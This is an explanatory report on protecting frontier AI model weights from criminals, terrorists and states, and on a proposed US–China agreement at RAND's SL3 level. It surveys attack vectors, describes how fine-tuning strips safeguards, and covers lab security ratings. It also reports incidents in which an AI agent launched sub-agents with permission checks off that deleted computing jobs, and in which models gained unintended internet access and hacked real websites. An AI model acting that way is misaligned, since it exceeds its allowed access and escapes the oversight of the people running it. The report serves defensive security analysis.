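# Hardening frontier AI labs against criminals and terrorists without stopping top-tier state attackers

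## What is being protected, from whom, and what is the proposal?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Criminal gangs, terrorist groups and foreign intelligence services might all want a copy, but they differ enormously in how much they can spend to get one. One proposal for cooperation between rival states, above all the United States and China, is based on that difference. The two governments would agree that labs must keep weights away from criminals and terrorists, but the agreement would not cover the far harder job of keeping weights away from each other's spies.

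### The file

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs made of many simple units with connections between them. A weight is a number for the strength of one connection (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report, 2026), and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its tasks well. Nearly all the money spent making a model goes into producing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, but RAND thought that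 easier to steal than the weights, and an attacker might work it out from the weights file itself.

Besides weights, labs hold secret techniques and know-how, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines. These can leak in a casual conversation but help only someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply them. Weights are a single digital object, terabytes in size, that anyone with the hardware to run them can use immediately. Their size helps the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block. But the lab cannot simply keep the weights offline, because customers expect the model to be available at all hours.

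Once a copy of a model's weights gets out, nobody can reliably recall it. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A stolen copy differs in that only the thief has it at first and may prefer not to share it, but the lab cannot control that choice.

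Stealing the weights also gets a thief past the lab's safeguards. Many of these are separate from the weights, including filters on questions and answers, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes even the filters that ship with downloadable models as trivial to disable. Refusals that the lab trained into the model are stolen with it, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to switch safeguards off. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, and that a developer can only hope to make the work onerous.

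Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, since the model then never learns it. Some teams have greatly reduced what a model knew about biological risks this way, but another found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to last only when it removes whole fields of science, which would be a large sacrifice for a company selling a general-purpose model.

Two models at or near the frontier have already leaked, Meta's Llama in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, gave neither leak much weight in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer. These cases therefore don't show how a lab that is seriously trying to protect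 its models would fare against a determined attacker, though they do support the point about recall.

### Ways in

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. An attacker who has one can get past a defence that the lab has set up correctly. Legitimate researchers who find such flaws tell the maker first and publish after the repair, so an attacker has to find the flaw before they do. A skilled gang may manage that once or twice. A state can collect zero-days in large numbers. Nevo's example was China, whose rules require researchers and organisations with a presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government.

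An insider is a person with legitimate access who takes the file out of grievance, for money, under threat or for a cause. In Nevo's example, 50 employees can read the weights, and the lab is 98 percent sure of each one. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. This assumes the 50 are independent, and nobody knows whether 98 percent is the right figure. Still, the example explains why security teams care so much about how many people have access.

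A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target buys or builds on. In an operation that began in 2019, a hacking group that analysts tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service planted a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, whose software manages other firms' networks. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The attackers selected more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, for closer attention, and went unnoticed for about 14 months.

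Security specialists call each distinct way of getting closer to the weights an attack vector. RAND listed 38.

### Five classes of attack

RAND also sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the definitions unchanged in July 2026. The figures are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | RAND's examples |
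|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, from outside | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies |
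| OC3, from inside | Far less expertise | Not specified | Far fewer resources | Real access to sensitive systems | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

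The OC3 class explicitly includes well-resourced terrorists, so protection that stops OC3 is, on paper, protection against terrorists as well as gangs. The class also includes insiders because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a professional gang, though the measures overlap only partly.

The budget grows tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a good criminal gang is closer in budget to a state's routine operations than those operations are to the same state's best work. But a gang cannot easily buy the legal impunity that a state gives its officers, or a state's taps on the communications network.

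The table defines its classes by capacity rather than by type of actor. RAND (2024) states explicitly that these definitions override the class titles and that the classes mark thresholds along a continuum. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it runs an untargeted campaign and as OC3 when it commits its full effort, and a gang that acquires better tools moves up the scale. An intelligence service that assigns only ten people and half a million dollars to a target is running something close to an OC3 operation, whichever state it serves.

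Researchers also know less about more capable attackers. Nevo thought that researchers understand OC1 and OC2 well, from tens of thousands of cases a year, and OC3 decently. For the levels above OC3, some experts told the RAND team that ordinary industry practice would stop any state, while others said that nothing physically possible would. Nevo thought that known breaches refuted the first view and that the second was somewhat overstated.

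### The proposal

RAND paired the classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop attacks from the class with the same number. In this report, the lower tier means protection up to SL3, and the upper tier means SL4 and SL5, which are aimed at states. The proposal is for rivals to agree on the lower tier and go no further.

The proposal starts from a common interest that already has support in both the US and China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays from an unofficial US–China dialogue that the Washington think tank runs with Tsinghua University. Kyle Chan argues there that both countries have a national interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks by non-state groups. He suggests common guardrails on what models will answer, an exchange of information about malicious users, and emergency hotlines. Qi Haotian agrees in reply that such cooperation is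 no concession to a rival, and wants it to proceed through limited, well-defined steps. None of Chan's three measures deals with theft, which is a real gap because guardrails constrain a model only while its maker is running it. Chan hopes that shared rules would keep terrorists from seeking out the least restricted model, but a group that had stolen a model's weights could avoid those rules.

An agreement on weight security would fill the gap, and there is a case for limiting it to the lower tier. A terrorist with either country's model can endanger the other's cities, so the American and Chinese governments each gain when the other's labs lock out OC3 attackers. Each government also wants to know what the other's labs are building, and perhaps to take it. A treaty demanding SL5 everywhere would require both countries' intelligence services to give up that valuable target, which neither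 would do happily. An agreement that stops at SL3 would shut out gangs, terrorists and lone insiders, while the services could still use any attacks that work above that level. Neither side would have to trust the other not to spy, since the agreement would include no such promise. Read charitably, the agreement also sets only a minimum, so each state can defend its own labs as far above SL3 as it likes.

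A stolen model becomes less valuable to a competitor as newer models are released, although Nevo thought a thief might still gain years. It remains just as useful to a group that wants to commit one terrible act. A government could therefore reasonably insist on strict protection against terrorists while accepting that some spies will succeed.

The proposal depends on a gap between what criminals can do and what states can do, and RAND found one. Its summary lists about a dozen attack vectors as beyond non-state attackers but within reach of states. The study's table of scores shows nine such vectors out of 38, which get the lowest score for every attacker class up to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5. They include planting an agent as a job candidate, reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions, and armed break-in. The lowest score means up to a 20 percent chance of success per operation,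 so "beyond" is slightly too strong. The other 29 vectors are open to some degree to both OC3 attackers and states.

The line could fall after SL3 or after SL4. A line after SL3 leaves room for the routine operations of state services, and the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 of those a year. It also leaves room for third countries, because two rivals who tolerate each other's spying at this level must also tolerate spying by every other agency with OC4 capacity. With a stricter line after SL4, only the top-priority operations of the most capable states, at up to a billion dollars each, would have a good chance of getting through. Nevo said that most countries can manage OC4 at most. The stricter line would therefore shut out most of the world's intelligence agencies and leave access to a few. It would also give the labs more margin against a criminal gang that is getting better.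 But the two rivals would lose their cheap, routine access to each other's labs, which is much of what the proposal was supposed to let them keep.

### Two ways it could fail

Defences against criminals may also shut out spies. SL3 is designed against an attacker who is already inside or has zero-days, and a spy often fits that description. RAND notes that measures against disloyal employees also hinder outsiders who pose as employees or take over their devices. An agreement aimed at lower-tier attackers could therefore unintentionally cut off an intelligence service that relies on a bribed engineer or a single software flaw. If intelligence services lost enough of their methods this way, they would be giving up far more than the proposal describes, and would have strong reason to oppose or weaken it.

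Gaps that a lab leaves open to state spies may also let criminals in. Nevo called security roughly a "weakest link" game, because a lab can get most things right and still lose the weights through the one kind of attack it neglected. If a state keeps a flaw secret or compromises a supplier, anyone else who finds that opening can use it too. People and tools also move between state and non-state groups, and Qi warns in the Brookings collection that the two domains "are not insulated from one another". A terrorist group without an OC4 operation of its own might still get in through an opening that one left behind, or get the weights from a state that had already stolen them.

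## How much more does it take to stop a state than a criminal gang?

Stopping a skilled criminal gang takes strict control over who can access the model weights and two separate layers of defence. Stopping a state's top-priority operation takes eight layers, a network cut off from the outside world, and chips more secure than any on sale in early 2026. Most of these estimates come from one source, the 2024 RAND study, so their reliability depends largely on RAND's methods.

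### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were security specialists from government and industry, independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND drew its 38 attack vectors from these interviews and from published work. It kept a vector if it could find a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

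The experts then judged how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each score covers a range of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). RAND showed the experts its draft scores, revised them, and held workshops where the experts could debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. When an expert called an attack impossible for a class of attacker but RAND knew of cases where it had happened, RAND relied on those cases. The final scores are RAND's rough estimate of the experts' central view.

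A score is the chance that one operation against one target brings the attacker closer to the weights. Stealing the weights may take several vectors in a row. RAND assumed that the target is an average technology company at SL1, so the scores do not show how a well-defended lab would fare. Where an attack consists of beating a particular defence, RAND assumed that the target has it. The scores also include willingness, so an attack that a gang could carry out but would think too risky scores low. An attacker with a 20 percent chance per attempt who makes five independent attempts has about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

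The table of scores gives a rough measure of the gap between the classes. An OC3 attacker has at least a 60 percent chance of success on 13 of the 38 vectors, including bribery and several supply-chain attacks. An OC4 operation has at least that chance on 18 vectors, and an OC5 operation on 29. As with the budgets, the gap between a gang and a state's routine operations is smaller than the gap between a state's routine operations and its best ones.

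### What only a state can do

These are the nine vectors that score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though RAND's text counts only eight:

| Attack vector | Chance for OC4 | Chance for OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor in the products or protocols that control access | 20–40% | 20–40% |
| Model extraction (working out the weights from the model's answers) | 20–40% | 40–60% |
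| Side channels (reading secrets from timing, power use or stray emissions) | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Slipping past physical access controls | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Putting pressure on the organisation itself | 40–60% | Over 80% |

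Military takeover probably explains the difference, because it is the only one of the nine that is also beyond OC4, though RAND does not say so. The "about a dozen" in RAND's summary is harder to explain. Adding wiretaps and a ready supply of zero-days, which both rise from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4, would make eleven, but any such count depends on where one sets the cutoff on a continuous scale.

Six of the nine depend more on people, force or pressure on the company than on code. Armed break-in scores only 1 for OC3, even though that class includes well-resourced terrorist groups and each score is supposed to be for the most capable actor in the class. A group that specialises in armed attack might do better, although it would still have to find the right machines and get terabytes of data out of the building.

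RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels, generally introducing a measure against a particular vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. SL3 therefore has few measures aimed specifically at these nine vectors, which are the clearest example of what an agreement at SL3 would leave open. States also have an advantage on most of the other vectors. An OC5 operation scores higher than an OC3 attacker on 24 of the remaining 29.

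### From SL3 to SL5

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, the set of defences it estimates is the minimum that would work. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a formal standard.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights sit | A few central stores, on dedicated machines | Physically separate servers with a few controlled connections | A fully isolated network, or sealed devices made for holding weights |
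| Suggested limit on data leaving | 1% of the weights' size a year, on some routes only | 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network, after review by several people |
| Security team | 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | As SL4, plus a group that hunts for zero-days |
| Staff with experience of state hackers | At least one | At least ten | As SL4 |
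| Guarding | Locks or guards at all times | No one or two people can get in without further approval | Several armed guards, and nobody works alone |
| Comparable US government rules | For contractors with sensitive unclassified data | FedRAMP High, for federal cloud services | For Top Secret material |
| Independent security layers | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Most staff who use the weights never need to read them, so SL3 has them work through an interface that makes copying hard. The simplest kind accepts text and returns only the model's output. For researchers who want to run their own code, a server might limit output to 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to 3.5 gigabytes a year, whereas the weights of some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024. Anyone who needs unrestricted access to the weights can work in a closed room where the machines have no outside connection and no storage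 devices go in or out.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. A copy with only four bits per weight still works decently, and part of a model might be enough to do harm. RAND therefore advises labs to set limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller. If much smaller models become dangerous, the method may stop working.

RAND also suggests that the lab let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 access the closed room, and at most 20 make copies. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and each authorised copy needs several approvals, including a senior executive's. To guard against insiders, the lab checks every employee's background and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to the weights or sensitive systems. Outside testers try to break in using employee credentials and the system's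 code.

All of this depends on two independent layers of security. A layer counts as independent if the lab believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if either fails, the lab treats the whole system as having failed.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, because an OC4 attacker may have many zero-days. If only software limits outgoing data, an attacker who takes over that software could bypass the limit. SL4 therefore enforces the limit with a cable that physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data, which is much harder to bypass.

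Such a limit can be severe. For a one-terabyte model, 5 percent a year is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 12 billion tokens of plain text at four bytes a token. Ten million customers sharing that output would each get about two pages a year. A lab could serve more people by running more protected sites, each with its own limit, but an attacker who broke into several could then take a different part of the model from each.

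SL4 also introduces confidential computing. Encryption normally protects a file only in storage or in transit. A machine has to decrypt the file to compute with it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it from memory. Confidential computing processes the file inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. The key to the weights never leaves that environment, only approved code runs there, and only the model's answers come out. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was valuable, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for production and did not protect against an attacker with physical access to the chip.

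SL4 also calls for different people, including security staff who can find important zero-days themselves and outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. RAND models the supervision of staff with direct access to the weights on the US programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. The lab vets its investors too, since a hostile one could press it to relax its security.

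SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. The first is a network with no outside connection, from which data leaves rarely and only on small storage media. The second is modeled on hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key on request but never release it. RAND wants a similar device for weights that can run or fine-tune the model but has no function for exporting them. Such devices would let a lab serve customers at SL5, but RAND knew of none in 2024.

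The requirements for suppliers and staff are similarly strict. The lab must make its own hardware and software or get them from makers recommended by highly trusted sources, such as the national security community. Senior officials and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support. If the lab loses an encryption key, it permanently loses the data, because attackers could also use any recovery method. If the service fails and the only quick repair would break a security rule, the service stays down.

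The number of layers doubles at each step because better attackers have more zero-days to use. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can beat any single layer 80 percent of the time. Two independent layers would let through 64 percent of attempts, four would let through 41 percent, and eight 17 percent. In practice, layers are rarely this independent, since several may rely on the same chip or the same administrator.

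### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. Their views on the levels above SL3 ranged much more widely, from the view that the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

If SL3 stopped every attacker, an agreement on SL3 would end the spying it was supposed to leave alone. If nothing could hinder OC5 attackers, leaving SL5 out of an agreement would make no difference, because no lab could ever achieve it. Known breaches of American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft are among the evidence against relying on SL3 alone.

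Opinions varied most on some of the abilities that set states apart, including side channels and a ready supply of zero-days. RAND suspected its scores for states were too low, partly because many of its national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some experts insisted that weights could not be safe unless labs limited access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and nearly painless and others thought ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

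Two governments that agreed on SL3 could therefore be fairly confident about what they were asking of their labs, but to agree on SL4 they would have to settle questions that divided RAND's experts.

### What the upper tier costs, and when it could exist

In 2024, RAND listed urgent steps for labs, including cutting the number of people with access, hardening interfaces, starting insider-threat programmes and building layered defences. These are largely SL3 measures, and RAND thought a lab that prioritised them could complete most of them within about a year. The critical measures against the most capable attackers might take five years. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected labs to need help from the national security community to reach it.

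SL4 falls between the two. To reach it, a lab must shrink its sensitive systems until staff can thoroughly check what remains, often by hand. RAND expected this to reduce productivity and convenience far more than anything at SL3. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review, so the lab would have to put great effort into securing it or write its own. The security team could veto product decisions.

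Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar break when they applied the framework to secret techniques. Their two lowest levels mostly extend normal company practice, and the third adds formal classification and stricter separation. The top two could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on remote work and travel, and some measures might need government support and years of preparation. The two studies share a method and some authors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

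*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft engineering standard that concentrates on the work labs must begin years ahead. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose named contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That date is close to RAND's guess of five years from 2024. The group is asking labs to keep the option open, which is much less demanding than running at SL5 now.

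The draft avoids the hardest part of RAND's version, which is serving the public over the internet. Its main case is a lab that has almost automated AI research, where the model is worth more working inside the lab than answering customers. The lab's whole SL5 network then has no outside connection. The weights sit in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Staff cannot freely write and run code inside an enclave, because every program must first pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature. Experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the network.

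This arrangement could rule out training one model across several sites, because anything above the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted storage devices and modern training exchanges a great deal of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry each day's training updates from site to site. They also leave open whether any long-distance network link can be safe from a state.

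Chips are one of the slowest parts because their makers must design in the security features before production, which takes years. According to the draft, as of March 2026, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the separate main processor, and commercial security designs did not cover physical attacks. This affects SL4 too, because RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for confidential computing that can withstand physical attack, once it is available, and the draft suggests that labs still could not buy it.

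Vetting is another weak point. A company can check public records and interview an applicant's references, but it cannot run a government security clearance investigation. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against OC5, and they note that laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a lab can monitor its staff.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that the American government should take on much of this work, because companies bear only part of the damage from a theft and a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind. Nevo proposes a national effort over two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Small pilot sites would run models without training them, and in an emergency could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale, government-owned sites would follow, costing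 tens of billions of dollars. That sum includes building the data centres themselves, so the extra cost of security must be smaller. Nevo thinks that if national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to do it.

Other experts still considered the main hardware unfinished in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and elsewhere what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, but neither item is among the recommendations they disclose as good for its business.

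No lab could have reached SL5 in 2026, so leaving it out of an agreement would give up no protection available that year. SL5 could become achievable around 2029 if the preparation goes well.

A state that wanted SL5 for its own labs would also have to show them some of the methods its intelligence services use against others. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter with real zero-days and other state methods, and to make the labs fix what they find. Nevo also asks the government to release protective technology for hardware, some of which it has so far withheld as too sensitive.

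## Whom can the leading labs keep out today?

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably keep most criminal gangs from getting their weights, but not a determined state. They may not have fully reached SL3. Outside assessments and Anthropic's own publications suggest this.

### The December ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing unspecified security reviews, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both labs were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Reuters, whose summary of the story appears in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify it independently.

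Anthropic responded that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The company added that it limits what it publishes about its controls to avoid helping attackers. Neither OpenAI nor RAND answered Reuters' questions.

Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports on-the-record comments from two former US officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers well below what it would take to stop China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said that labs could do a lot more and that the government should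 require it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Neuberger also saw a mismatch between how the labs talk about danger and what they spend on security.

Anthropic's objection matters because outsiders cannot see much of what SL3 covers. An assessor without access to a lab can study its published policies and past incidents but cannot test its two security layers, so the rating could be too low or too high. In the comments Reuters printed, Anthropic did not claim a higher rating.

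"Just below SL3" could also describe very different labs. One could have nearly everything SL3 calls for but fall short because of a single weak layer, while another could lack a whole programme, such as the one against insiders.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. These estimates may come from the same few well-informed people, so a second one adds only a little confidence.

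The labs are not unusual in being vulnerable to China. The New York Times reported on the same day that hackers with suspected ties to China had breached several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. China denies such accusations.

### Whom Anthropic tries to stop

Anthropic has described in some detail which attackers it is trying to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 belong to separate scales, despite their similar names. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the aim as keeping model weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal them.

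When Anthropic first applied ASL-3, in May 2025, its policy's list of attackers to stop included terrorist organisations and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The February report describes the attackers to stop more loosely, as most non-state attackers, and gives criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies as examples. The last column below is a rough match because RAND sorts operations by capacity and Anthropic mostly sorts attackers by type.

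| Attacker | Does ASL-3 aim to stop them? | Nearest RAND class |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Yes | Up to OC3 |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes, by name in the 2025 policy | Up to OC3 |
| State programmes using untargeted techniques | Yes, by name in the 2025 policy | OC3 or below |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Yes | Up to OC3 |
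| Employees who have such access or can request it | No | OC3 |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, able to build new attacks from zero-days | No | OC3 or OC4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | OC4 and OC5 |

ASL-3 seems to protect against less than SL3 in two ways. SL3 covers insiders with real access, but Anthropic's standard excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, who are those with standing access to the systems that process them and those who can request temporary access. RAND also expected a skilled gang to have the occasional zero-day, whereas Anthropic excludes the non-state groups that are best at using them. The second difference may be small, because a gang with a state's resources might count as OC4 anyway. The first is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with rating ASL-3 just below SL3.

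Anthropic's promise about terrorists may also have exceptions, because it doesn't name the ten or so groups it excludes, and one of them could be a terrorist organisation with a state sponsor and good hackers.

Anthropic doesn't claim to stop attackers it leaves out of scope, such as a dishonest engineer, but several of its controls would still hinder one. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and network limits slow large transfers. Technical rules also prevent anyone from writing the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter.

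Most of the other controls in the February report deal with outsiders who have planted malicious software or stolen a password. Employees' computers run only approved programs, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Staff log in with physical keys that do not work on fake login pages. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even when the password is right. Anthropic also separates its more sensitive networks from the rest and collects logs in one place, where software scans them for unusual activity.

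Anthropic does not list some of the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark, such as repeated screening of staff with access. But it calls the ten controls it lists only its "notable" ones, so it may well have others. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls required at each level, but the company found the lists too rigid and dropped them. This gives its engineers room to adapt but leaves outsiders with less to check.

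### What Anthropic admitted in August

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the 186-page document, Anthropic still treated sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days as out of scope for its weight security. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. Its claim about itself is more convincing than its claim about others, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Anthropic can't see inside its competitors, and its own shortcomings look less serious if they share them.

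Anthropic expects attackers to become harder to keep out. It is taking on more computing capacity from more providers, some of which have less mature security than others. AI is improving faster than defences are, which makes attackers more capable. Stealing a model's weights also becomes more attractive as labs close off other ways of getting its abilities, such as distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on thousands of another model's answers.

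Anthropic again listed ten security controls, but it removed caveats about six of them from the public version, and readers can't tell which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also means outsiders can't use the list to judge how close the company is to SL3.

Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited organisations because it found the model so capable at hacking. The widely available Fable 5 has the same weights, with broader filters around them. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any of the filters, so Anthropic's safeguards depend on keeping the weights from being stolen.

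Some of the incidents in the August report involved people with far fewer resources than a state. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Because the contractors came in through a supplier's platform and could only send questions to the models, the case is weaker evidence about how well the weights are protected than about detection, which depended on the outside tip.

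In another case, an employee gave an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring of AI activity still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters, and a human insider might exploit the same gaps.

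*Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a larger failure of the same sort. During evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A lab stores its weights away from its test machines and may monitor them far better, but catching a thief also depends on noticing traffic that should not be there.

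Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot that it could have kept quiet. That openness complicates comparisons between labs, because a lab that publishes fewer incidents may be telling the public less. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can request an outside review of the risk report, had not asked for one, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

### What Anthropic plans to do

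In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic plans a major hardening of its internal systems by 1 July 2027. It aims to finish "a strong majority" of its listed improvements, which is an odd target because it writes in the same passage that security depends on the weakest link. Anthropic has also added goals for the physical security of its own data centres as it builds more of them.

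By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have complete central records of its critical development work and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and other AI systems. This goal deals with insiders more directly and, if it works, would help protect against the people ASL-3 now leaves out.

Anthropic has also looked into much stricter protection. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It also postponed part of this research so that staff could work on ordinary hardening first. By October it had built a prototype of its main working environment under extreme security, mostly to measure the loss of productivity, and had done less on physical protection. It had begun moving some of the necessary controls into its real systems and planned to run some models in isolated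 environments soon. This work towards the upper tier is at an early stage and has no completion date. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that labs are also hiring from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the general hardening is due months later and is not among the examples it gives of those goals. Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but it does not promise a specific level of effectiveness because attackers keep adapting.

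### Other labs

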